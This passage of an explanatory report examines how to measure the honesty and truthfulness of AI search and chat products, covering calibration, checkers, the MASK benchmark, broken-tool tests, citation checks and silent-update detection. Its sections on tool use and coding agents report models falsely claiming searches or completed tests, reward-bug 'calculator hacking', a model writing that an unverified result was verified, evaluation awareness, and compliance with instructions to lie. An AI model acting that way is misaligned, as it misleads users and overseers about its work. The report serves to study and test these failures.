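0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or 35%.

The expected number of true claims is still nine. A reader who wants one fact from the report can rely on the 90%, but a reader whose decision depends on all ten should expect at least one to be false. Each claim would need about 99% confidence for the whole report to have a 90% chance of being error-free.

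The 35% figure assumes that the errors are independent. If all ten claims come from one page that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance that all are true is 90%. At the other extreme, if exactly one of the ten must be false, the chance is zero. The ten confidence figures are the same in every case, so working out the report's reliability also requires knowing how the errors are related.

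Calibrated parts can give a miscalibrated answer to a single question too. To find the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse, one model might identify the spouse and another look up the birthplace. If the first step is right 90% of the time, and the second is right 90% of the time when it gets the right name, the final answer is right about 81% of the time. But a model whose confidence estimate covers only its own step will report 90%.

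Agreement between parts can also mislead. Suppose two models each examine a yes-or-no question that started at even odds, and each reports 80% confidence in "yes", or odds of 4 to 1. If they used independent evidence, the combined odds are 16 to 1, and "yes" is about 94% likely. If both read the same page, the right figure is still 80%. A harness that counts votes without checking the sources gives the same result in both cases.

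Calibration is an average over the questions used to measure it. A model might be right on 95% of old facts and 65% of recent ones while stating 80% confidence for both. On an even mix of the two, it is right 80% of the time and so is perfectly calibrated. If a product answers the old questions from a database and sends the model only the recent ones, the model will be overconfident by 15 percentage points, even though its weights haven't changed.

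### A careless writer with a good checker

A system can also be better than its parts. Suppose a generator writes 100 claims, of which 20 are false, and a checker removes 18 of the false claims along with 4 of the 80 true ones. The published answer has 78 claims, two of them false, so the error rate falls from 20% to 2.6%. If the checker catches only half of the false claims and still removes 4 true ones, the error rate is 11.6%.

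This works better when the checker and the generator make different mistakes. A checker that runs on the same model may share the generator's misconceptions. A checker that only compares claims with the cited page will approve the 1923 date for the bridge.

Some systems send rejected drafts back for rewriting, which weakens the check further. If the generator can't answer a question, every draft might be false. If the checker wrongly approves one false draft in ten, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten false drafts gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A developer who tested the checker on single drafts would expect 10%. The system needs a limit on attempts, after which it reports that it has no answer.

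Training a generator to satisfy a weak checker would be worse, because the training would favour whichever falsehoods the checker misses. Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. This definition does not mention belief, so a generator trained this way could come close to lying in that sense even if nobody, including the developer, knew its answers were false.

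### A model told to mislead

An operator can make an honest model mislead people in several ways. It can put false product data in the system prompt, which the model then repeats in good faith. It can forbid the model to mention a defect, which leaves the customer misinformed even though every sentence is true. Or it can tell the model to assert something the model "knows" is false, in which case the model can stay honest only by declining.

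MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, tests whether models decline. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public, and typically works as follows.

1. The model receives a "pressure prompt", written by a person, that gives it a reason to state something false.
2. In separate conversations, the tester asks about the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions check that the belief is consistent.
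3. A judge model works out which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares the statement with the belief. A contradiction counts as a lie.

The test does not measure omissions, and it does not count evasive replies or cases with no consistent belief as lies. One of its six kinds of prompt closely matches the dishonest operator. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes this kind as a system prompt that privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. These examples need no separate questions about belief, because the system prompt already contains the facts.

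Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports a decline on this test. The company ran the public examples on Mythos 5.1 (n = 904) and counted how often the model did not contradict its own belief. The rates were 85% for Mythos 5.1, 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the card by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The margin of error on the 85% is a little over two points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the decline. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic card, also lists higher rates for two older models, 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

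Anthropic traces the decline to system prompts. When a system prompt steered Mythos 5.1 towards a falsehood, such as that aliens built the pyramids or that the moon landing was faked, the model was more likely to write it. In its written reasoning, the model identified the claim as false but complied, partly because it judged the request "low-harm".

Whether such a reply deceives anyone depends on the product. The pyramid story would mislead a history tutor's students, but a conspiracy-themed party game could use it without misleading players. MASK was designed to exclude obvious fiction, but it builds the intent to mislead into its prompts and does not check for it in each reply. The automatic judge is also imperfect. Its verdicts matched hand-labelled ones 86.4% of the time in the original study, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact rates.

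But the same system card also reports that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models in an automated audit, in which other AI models put it through about 4,100 simulated investigations. The two findings are compatible because the audit's measure of "user deception" counts only deception that nobody asked for, and a separate measure covers compliance with instructions to deceive. A business that writes its own honest system prompt has more reason to care about unprompted deception, while a customer who can't see the system prompt has reason to care about both kinds.

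Anthropic repeated part of the audit on the full Fable 5.1 product, which, like Fable 5, sends some blocked requests to other models. The product did slightly worse on several measures of misbehaviour because those other models behaved worse.

More capable models will not necessarily be more honest under pressure. Across 27 models in the 2025 study, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Ren and colleagues conclude that honesty depends more on developers' design choices than on capability. The 85% describes a past version of the model, which Anthropic has since upgraded (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 9 November 2026).

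### Three accounts of who is being honest

Philosophers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends the hearer to accept as true. This definition explains why the false date is a mistake and the operator's order is a fraud. Evans and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on it alone for AI. Testers can't read the beliefs of an arbitrary system, and a tangled network may have no identifiable speaker. A rule that requires only honesty also rewards what they call strategic delusion, where a system comes to believe a useful falsehood and can then state it honestly. In a search product, an operator could cause this without retraining the model, by removing unfavourable documents from the index so that an honest generator repeats what is left.

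Evans and colleagues therefore prefer truthfulness, a standard that applies to the system's output, whatever its parts believe. A company can't escape this standard by dividing the work among many components. The standard's weakness is that somebody has to decide what is true. They suggest allowing disputed claims if the system expresses enough doubt, and they acknowledge that political interests could take control of the institutions that judge what is true.

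A third approach treats the whole group as the speaker. In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that a group can make an assertion through someone authorized to speak for it. The group lies if it believes the statement is false and intends to deceive. A group believes something only if a significant share of its operative members, roughly those whose views determine what the group does, believe it on grounds that fit together. The company in the opening example can therefore lie even if its spokesperson is sincere.

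Lackey argues against the view, held by Margaret Gilbert and others, that a group believes what its members jointly commit to as the group's position. Suppose tobacco executives all know that smoking is dangerous but agree on "smoking is safe" as the company's position. Lackey objects that, on this view, the company would sincerely believe its own propaganda and so could not be lying.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit defend another rival view, that a group can hold a belief most of its members reject. This can easily happen in an AI system. Suppose a harness publishes a claim if its source is both reliable and up to date, and three checkers vote on each condition. One thinks the source meets both conditions, another thinks it is reliable but out of date, and the third thinks it is up to date but unreliable. Each condition passes two to one, so the harness publishes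 the claim. All three checkers voted honestly, but two of them would have rejected it. On List and Pettit's view, the system may well believe the claim, because it acts on it, though this is doubtful on Lackey's view.

The accounts give these verdicts on the four cases:

| Case | Speaker's beliefs and intentions | Truthfulness of the output | Group as speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copy of a false page | Honest mistake | Fails; negligent if the system could have known better | Honest mistake |
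| True sentences that mislead | Honest, unless someone chose them to mislead | Passes the narrow standard, fails the broad one | Deceptive if the company knows and intends the effect |
| Careless writer, good checker | Unclear, since the writer and the checker differ | Passes if few errors get through | Honest if the checker's verdict counts as the group's belief |
| Operator orders a falsehood and the model complies | Operator and model both dishonest | Fails | The operator's company lies |

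Group accounts work best in the last case, where people at the company know the truth. They are less useful for everyday answers, because nobody at a search company has any belief about most of the facts its product states. The narrow truthfulness standard covers those answers, but the supplement example passes it. A tester therefore needs to measure at least two things, whether the output is true and whether it leaves out something that would change the reader's mind.

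### What the parts have to pass on

The spokesperson misled the public because her colleagues' knowledge never reached her. This suggests that honest parts would make an honest system if the model that writes the answer received any information in the system that would give the user reason to doubt that answer, and were free to report it.

To keep the whole system honest, each claim has to be passed along with its source and date, so that the writer can attribute it and notice when two "independent" findings come from one page. Each part has to pass on its uncertainty, and the writer has to work out the confidence of the whole answer instead of copying a figure from the last step. The search has to report what it left out, such as the eight trials that didn't fit, and the checker has to record how many drafts it rejected. The operator must not be able to order false statements or suppress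 a warning that the user needs.

A system that met all these conditions would be honest but not always truthful, since it could still give the wrong date for the bridge if every page and every model had it wrong. Evans and colleagues warn that users may come to ignore constant caveats, as they do long terms of service, so the system would also need to be selective about what it shows. The writer could leave out most of the detail until asked, which would make follow-up questions far more useful. The user who asks about the supplement could then learn about the other eight trials, provided the model reports its own searches truthfully.

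## Does the system tell the truth about its own searches and actions?

Suppose a product answers, "I checked two sources, and the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932." If no search ran, the date is right but the claim about checking sources is false, and a user who trusts the date because of that claim has been misled. A model with tools can make false statements like this about what it searched, ran, read or checked.

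A closed-book test can't detect false claims a system makes about its own searches and actions, because the grader checks only the factual answer, such as a date. Checking the reply against the web doesn't help either, because web pages don't record whether the system ran a search, so the tester needs a log of what the system did.

OpenAI reports in its GPT-5 system card that o3, its previous leading reasoning model, sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, reported finishing tasks it hadn't finished, or invented past experiences. OpenAI thinks training can teach this behavior, since a model that fools a fallible grader gets the same reward as one that did the work. The company calls a reply deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. That definition doesn't mention intent, so a "deception rate" can include honest mistakes.

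### Breaking the search tool on purpose

The broken-tool test has three steps.

1. The tester picks a question that normally requires a search, such as who runs a certain company now.
2. The harness withholds the search tool or returns an error every time the model calls it.
3. A grader reads the final answer and checks whether it is open about the problem.

A model can pass and still be helpful, for instance by giving the name it remembers and warning that it couldn't check whether the name is current. It fails if it presents the name as the result of a search. If it gives the name without comment, the result may depend on the version of the test. The 2026 version counts any final message that doesn't acknowledge the missing tool as a failure. OpenAI's earlier versions counted replies that a grader classified as deceptive, and a name without comment might not have been classified that way.

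The first two rows below come from the GPT-5 card and the other two from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. The figures are percentages of replies classified as deceptive.

| Model | Broken browsing tool | Impossible coding tasks | Real user traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 61 | 47 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 11 | 17 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 9.4 | 17.6 | 7.7 |
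| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 9.1 | 25.6 | 1.6 |

GPT-5 probably did much better than o3 because OpenAI trained it on the same kind of situation. During training, OpenAI disabled its tools or made them return error codes, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do the task. The test shows that this training worked for obvious failures. It is weaker evidence about how GPT-5 behaves when a search tool fails without an error message, for example by returning only half a page.

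A related test removes the images from questions about charts. Some prompts demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, which leaves no room for a warning. GPT-5.2 answered these anyway 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 put following the format ahead of declining to answer.

Products often impose such formats because other software has to read the answer. A developer can reduce the problem by allowing a reply such as "unavailable". That wouldn't have eliminated the problem here, since GPT-5.2 still answered 54% of the time under looser formats.

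### Coding agents that report on their own work

A coding agent may take hundreds of steps and then write a short summary. Few users read all the steps, so they rely on the summary and may not notice if the agent claims to have run tests that it never ran.

OpenAI tests this with tasks that contain an obstacle the agent can't overcome, such as missing network access or a job far too large to finish. GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 on 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. The deception rate rose from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 to 25.6% for GPT-5.2, but OpenAI considers some of those failures arguably benign. For example, when the task didn't match the code it was working on, GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole codebase from scratch, which isn't what the user wanted but differs from claiming success without trying.

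A case in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is harder to excuse. While working inside the company, GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model of July 2026, edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. According to the program monitoring it, Sol knew this was untrue. When challenged, Sol found that the script had assigned the known target value and that the integral had never produced it. Checking the number would not have exposed the false statement, because the number was the expected one.

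### A working tool used for show

GPT-5.1 did slightly better than GPT-5 on the broken-tool test, but its deception rate in real traffic was more than three times GPT-5's. The main cause of this deception arose when the tool was working, so the broken-tool test missed it.

A bug during training rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of web tools, according to an OpenAI passage quoted by a forum user, Jayjader. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. OpenAI called this "Calculator Hacking" and said it accounted for most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release. A log that recorded only "browser used" would have supported the false impression, so a tester has to see what the model typed into the browser.

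The traffic figures come from a monitor, a second model that reads the reasoning the first model writes before it answers. In a check on an internal set of conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive replies. If it did equally well on real traffic, its false alarms and misses would almost cancel out, and GPT-5's true rate of deceptive replies would be about 2.0%. The monitor also flags invented facts and overconfidence, so the rate of false reports about tools must be lower than the total rate of deception.

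OpenAI has replayed real conversations to look for the same behaviour before releasing newer models. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it took conversations between users and GPT-5.2, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and labelled the results automatically. The behaviours it looked for included using the calculator to avoid citations.

In a similar replay, OpenAI found no calculator hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol and about 30% fewer false reports of completed work than with GPT-5.5. The company compared many behaviours and accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm for each, so some of the reported changes could be due to chance. Replays use ordinary requests instead of traps, so they reflect everyday use better than a broken-tool test does, but they test only the last reply in each conversation.

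### What a tenfold improvement means

The newest results are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026). With both models at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge a missing search tool ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks chosen to tempt the models into dishonesty, Sol made misleading statements four times as often as Astra. These included false claims about completed actions, tool access, verification and work continuing in the background.

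A tenfold gap could mean 50% versus 5%, or 1% versus 0.1%. Sol's rate can't exceed 100%, so Astra failed at most 10% of the time on the search test and misreported at most 25% of the difficult jobs on the coding test. The true rates may be far lower.

On 22 September, OpenAI added results for two other models, using slightly revised tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was nearly 16 times that of its successor, GPT-6 Sol, on the search test and nearly 8 times on the coding test. For the small Luna models, the rate fell to about a third on both tests. By the same arithmetic, GPT-6 Luna could still hide a missing search about one time in three. Astra's figure of 10 comes from the earlier version of the test, so the figure of 16 doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra.

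Astra may also have recognised some of the tests. When OpenAI replayed its own staff's coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.8% of runs, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking a model with no search tool a question that needs a search is odd enough to arouse suspicion.

OpenAI ran both deception tests without the developer prompt that it includes in all its own products to prevent this kind of deception, so neither test measured the product. The results show how the model tends to behave when nobody has told it to be open about such failures. They are most relevant to outside companies that build on the model without a similar prompt. ChatGPT users probably see fewer false reports, but we can't tell from these tests how many fewer.

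The prompt could also change the gap between the models. Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI tested models on simulated office work with and without instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation. Without the instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases or leaked data, in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With them, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate fell from 5.5 times Astra's to 2.7 times because Sol had more room to improve. An instruction against deception might shrink the tenfold gap in the same way. Testing both models again with the usual prompt would show whether it does.

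OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives absolute rates for an "internal hallucination benchmark", 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are unlikely to be the broken-search results, because the two rates differ by a factor of 2.9, not 10. They fit the announcement's claim that Astra is three times less likely to misdescribe its own capabilities. If that is what the benchmark measures, the 4.2% that Fortune reported at launch is a rate of false claims about what the model can do, and it has little to do with the 51% from Artificial Analysis' closed-book test.

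### Invented addresses and dead links

Most users never read a coding agent's summary, but anyone who uses a chatbot with search sees citations. A citation implies that the system found the page and used it.

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, checked whether the web addresses cited by chatbots were real. Their data came from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, who donated 171,264 conversations with logs of the searches, results and citations. They also sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to models from the same four companies through the companies' developer services. They classified the cited addresses as valid, unverifiable, hallucinated or dead, and found that 1–2% were hallucinated in both the donated conversations and the developer-service responses.

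When a link in the system's answer returns "page not found", the system may have invented the address, or the link may be dead, meaning that the page once existed but its owner has since moved or deleted it. The difference matters because the system is responsible for an invented address but usually not for a dead link. An archived copy proves that the page once existed, but archives miss many pages, so a tester who relies on them will count some dead links as invented.

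One or two percent is a low rate per citation, but ChatGPT's replies with search contained four citations on average. If invented addresses occur independently, about 4% to 8% of such replies would contain at least one. References failed more often on HalluHard's research questions, even with search on, but there a real source cited with the wrong details also counted as a failure.

Some of the hallucinated addresses were in the search results, so the model passed on what it received. The fault then lies with the search tool or its index, unless the page existed too briefly to leave a trace. Other hallucinated addresses never appeared in the results. Based on the study's counts, 5.3% of the addresses that ChatGPT cited were missing from its logged results, as were 4.6% of Claude's, 0.4% of Grok's and none of DeepSeek's. Amani and colleagues attribute these to the model's memory but acknowledge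 that such attributions are approximate.

Many of the web addresses that a model cites from memory probably work. A user who clicks on one finds a real page and assumes that the system has just read it, when the model may only have recalled the address. Software that checks for broken links would pass it. The only way to discover that the system didn't read the page is to compare the citation with the search log.

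The list of citations can also be incomplete. For between 14% and 53% of claims in the ChatGPT, Claude and Grok data, the support was in pages that the search returned but the reply didn't cite. These omissions make the citations a poor record of what the system read, even where the cited pages support the text, though leaving out a source isn't a false statement.

### Telling an error from a lie

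Suppose a system replies, "I searched and found no reports of a recall", although the search had failed. If the harness turned the error into an empty list of results, the model reported what it received and made an honest mistake. If the model received the error message, its reply contradicted that message and was quite possibly a lie. A grader can check the log to see what the model received, but can't tell from the final answer alone.

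The model's written reasoning often contains no plan to deceive, even when its final answer is misleading. OpenAI reviewed cases from tests with unreliable tools where GPT-5.6 Sol gave a misleading reply and a monitor that read only its reasoning missed it. Sol had noticed that its tools were unavailable. It often treated the failure as temporary, considered workarounds or even planned to disclose it, and then wrote a final answer that could present unverified work as completed. These replies are deceptive by OpenAI's definition. Whether they are lies depends on how much weight one gives to an intention to deceive that the model never wrote down.

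Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so the absence of such information is now weaker evidence of honesty. Comparing the final answer with the log avoids this problem, as long as the log includes the model's tool calls and their results.

A product can use data from the harness, rather than the model's own account, to show the user whether a search ran, what the query was and whether it returned an error. Anthropic's apps did something similar when they notified users that Claude Opus 4.8 had answered in place of Claude Fable 5. A search notice can show that a search took place and which pages came back, but not whether the model read them properly, so someone still needs to open the sources to verify a claim such as "I checked both sources and they agree".

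## Can a test be repeated when the web and the model keep changing?

Suppose a search product answers 100 of 1,000 questions wrong in March and 120 of the same 1,000 wrong in June. The developer may have changed the model, pages on the web may have changed, or the increase may be due to chance. A result from a live product should therefore be reported with its date. For example, the news results of Suzgun and colleagues describe the chatbots and the web of February 2026.

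### What can change between two runs

At least nine things can differ between the March run and the June run.

| What can change | Example | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer retrains the model | Keep a copy of downloadable weights; for closed models, request a dated version if the developer offers one |
| Harness | A new instruction makes the model search less | Fix it in a system the tester builds; in a commercial product, usually neither fix it nor see it |
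| Search provider | The product switches search engines | Choose one in the tester's own system; otherwise it is often unknown |
| Index | The engine drops or re-ranks a page | Record the addresses returned, if the product reveals them |
| Page content | A newspaper corrects an article | Save a copy on the day of the test |
| User location | The engine favours local pages | Send every question from the same place |
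| Random sampling | The model happens to choose a different word | Reduce it with settings, where available, and measure it by repeating |
| Judge model | A new grader is stricter | Store the answers and grade both sets with one judge |
| True answer | A company appoints a new chief executive | Record the date for which each answer holds |

Downloading a model's weights keeps the model the same between tests only if the tester also runs the downloaded copy. Artificial Analysis found that a commercial service running the same weights can score lower.

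The harness can change a model's behavior a lot even when the weights stay the same. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to three OpenAI models and swapped the instructions that tell each model when to search. o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with its own and on no more than 169 with any other set, so the model itself had a larger influence than the instructions. The instructions came from reverse-engineered system prompts and may not match the real ones exactly.

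A change of search provider could be just as disruptive. In the same study, Reddit and YouTube were the most common sites in the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, while Claude's search returned neither. Location may matter too, though there is less evidence for this. Suzgun and colleagues sent all their news questions from the United States. Stanford HAI's account of that study, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, reports that nine of the ten most-cited sites were mainly in English, although only one of the six BBC services was in English. Repeating the test from Delhi or Cairo would show how much of the tilt toward English sites was due to location.

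Even a published figure can change, as when OpenAI replaced the hallucination rate in its GPT-6 Astra announcement within hours.

### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. It tested five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. The charity published its first results in October as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff annotated by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Full Fact considers a chatbot consistent if it gives materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded.

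Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. Only a handful of answers changed enough to count as clear failures of consistency, including one case in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. But a tester who asked only on one day could record an error that another tester would miss the next day.

Full Fact also found that some answers presented outdated information as current, and others applied the rules of one part of the UK to all four nations. Repeating a question doesn't necessarily expose these errors, because a chatbot can give the same outdated figure every day.

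Asking a model 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers, but on only 22 topics. If the model misstates one rule every day, that single misconception produces 70 wrong answers. The benchmark is therefore better at detecting unstable answers than at ranking chatbots by overall truthfulness.

With only one answer a day, testers also can't tell drift from random sampling. If a chatbot is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, the web may have changed overnight, or the chatbot may give the wrong answer one time in five on any day. Asking ten times each day would help distinguish the two.

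*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tested opinions rather than facts, using repeated runs and repeated days in the weeks before the US midterm elections. For most models, the average difference between two days' ratings of presidential actions grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points as the gap between the days widened from one to 25. This suggests that much of the difference was noise, since real drift would usually build up. Mistral was the exception. Its difference grew from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because its system changed once in the middle of the month. Testing only at the start and end of the month would have shown a difference but not the sudden jump.

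### Products that search more each month

Conversations that users donated to Amani and colleagues show a slower drift, with the share of prompts that triggered a web search rising over time on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The share also rose within individual topics, so changes in what people asked about can't fully explain the increase. Newer reasoning models searched more than older ones. The donors were not a random sample, with 310 people for ChatGPT and about 100 for each of the others, but the trend was the same on all four products.

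As a result, a closed-book test now covers a smaller share of what these products do. More searching also affects models differently. Amani and colleagues took the prompts on which each model had chosen to search and reran them with search disabled. An AI judge scored factuality on a scale up to 5. GPT-5.3-chat scored 3.50 with search and 2.81 without, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. If both models searched more often, GPT-5.3-chat could become more accurate and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly less accurate. These scores are rough, because the judge came within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time.

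Citation habits also differ, and they varied more between companies than among models from one company. In the donated conversations, DeepSeek cited 34.1% of the addresses its searches returned, ChatGPT 13.3% and Grok 1.8%. Trends in this rate are easy to misread because it depends on how many addresses the searches return. ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 per prompt. If an update doubled that number and the model cited as many pages as before, the citation rate would halve, but the user would see no difference in the answer.

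### Detecting silent updates

A silent update is a change that a company makes to a model, index or harness without announcing it or changing the product name. The best-known early study of such changes, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models got worse at some tasks and better at others. GPT-4 followed fewer of the users' instructions in June, while GPT-3.5 showed no consistent change in how many it followed.

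Their most quoted result also shows how easily a test can exaggerate drift. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. But every number in the test was prime, so a model that only switched its usual answer from "yes" to "no" would seem to have lost nearly all its ability. After the researchers added numbers that were not prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The model's behaviour had certainly changed, but the first figures greatly overstated its loss of ability.

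Chen, Zaharia and Zou could make this comparison because OpenAI offered the two versions under separate names. But many API names point to whatever version is current. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through one such name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

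Rerunning a full benchmark every day to catch such changes is expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper methods. A model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing among them. Some APIs return these probabilities as logarithms. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token and checks whether the probabilities have shifted. The researchers checked 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, about 15% of the total.

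They call the changes "suspected" because they had no record of what the providers had done. Their threshold required a reading to be at least 12 standard deviations above the service's running average and also large in absolute terms. Hourly testing needs a strict threshold because four months of it produces about 2,900 checks per service, and an ordinary 5% threshold would give roughly 145 false alarms on a service that never changed.

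Only some APIs reveal log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the output text. It first looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two next tokens are almost tied, and then watches how often the model picks each one. With only two candidates, the chance of choosing the first is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)),

where *d* is the gap between the tokens' raw scores and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. At an exact tie, the chance is 50%. Suppose an update moves the gap to 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the chance barely changes, to 50.5%, but at 0.01 it jumps to 88%, which a small number of samples can reveal. In the researchers' tests, the method was about as accurate as ones that use log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

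This kind of alarm shows that something in the model service changed, but not whether its answers got worse. *You've Changed* (2025) detects updates from ordinary generated text but acknowledges that its method cannot identify why an application's behaviour changed. Some changes also go undetected, because a prompt that triggers no search cannot reveal a new search index, and an API test cannot reveal a new system prompt in the company's app. The alarms are most useful for deciding when to rerun a truthfulness test. A tester can monitor the retriever separately by sending it the same queries every day and comparing the web addresses it returns.

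### How large does a change have to be?

In the opening example, the error rate rose from 10% to 12%. For a run of *n* independent questions with error rate *p*, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

With *p* = 0.10 and *n* = 1,000, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or 1.9 points either way. Two independent runs each have sampling error, so the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large as for one run, or 1.34 points. The runs must therefore differ by about 2.6 points to show a change at the 95% level, so a rise of 2 points is too small.

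Waiting until the two margins no longer overlap, as some readers do, is too strict, since it would require a gap of about 3.7 points. But even a test with a 2.6-point threshold will miss many real changes. If the true error rate rose by exactly 2.6 points, the test would detect the rise only about half the time. The rise would have to be about 4 points for an 80% chance of detection.

But the tester asked the same questions both times and can compare the answers in pairs. Suppose 40 answers went from right to wrong and 20 went from wrong to right. If the product hadn't changed, each of the 60 flips would have been equally likely to go either way, and the standard error of the net change would be √60, or 7.7 questions. The net change of 20 questions is 2.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in a hundred comparisons, so the same rise of 2 points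 is now good evidence of a change.

Pairing helps because most questions get the same result twice. If the two runs were unrelated, about 180 of the 1,000 results would differ (2 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 1,000). The threshold would then be 1.96 × √180, or 26 questions, which is the same 2.6 points as before. With 60 differing results, the threshold is 15 questions, or 1.5 points.

Some results flip between runs even if nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument* recommends measuring these flips with a null test, which compares two runs of the same version. The closest published figures it found are from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, where models' answers differed between runs 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. If results on 1,000 questions flipped at those rates, a paired test could detect net changes as small as about 1.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively.

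Repeating each run lowers the threshold further. Suppose a product always gets 60 of the 1,000 questions wrong, always gets 860 right and gets each of the other 80 wrong half the time. Its error rate is 10%. Two single runs will differ on about 40 questions by chance, so the paired threshold is 1.2 points. Running the questions five times in March and five times in June, then comparing the averages, lowers the threshold to about 0.55 points.

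Repeating the test does much less to make the estimated error rate on questions in general more precise. In this example, five runs reduce the margin of error only from 1.9 to 1.7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from which 1,000 questions the tester happened to choose. Reducing that uncertainty would take more questions, since repeated runs mainly help to detect change.

Repeated runs also measure reliability, which users care about directly. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which asks easy questions many times. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time on just over 92% of the groups of easy questions. When one success was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. A small chance of error can produce this gap. A model that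 is right 99.2% of the time will get ten answers in a row right only about 92% of the time (0.992¹⁰).

Five runs in one afternoon use the same web and probably the same version of the product, so they measure only the variation from random sampling. Runs on different days also pick up changes in the index and pages. But a tester who compares each day's results with those from a fixed starting point for ten weeks, at the usual 5% threshold, should expect three or four false alarms even if the product hasn't changed.

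### What each remedy gives up

The simplest remedy is a dated snapshot, a version of the model that the developer promises not to alter. The weights then stay fixed until the developer retires the snapshot, but the search engine that the model calls can still change. Snapshots are also usually available only through the API, which can behave differently from the app. Amani and colleagues found that Claude cited 19.9% of the addresses it retrieved in users' conversations and 39.7% through the API. For Grok, the figures were 1.8% and 25.5%. The prompts and model versions also differed, so these gaps don't show how much difference the app itself makes, but they are large enough to cast doubt on using API results to judge what users see.

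A frozen document collection, such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus, also keeps the index and the pages fixed, so another team can test a new model on exactly the same documents years later. That makes it the best choice for comparing retrievers or generators. But it leaves out pages that fail to load, the commercial engine's own ranking, breaking news and newly published falsehoods, so a product could do well on it and still repeat a new rumour.

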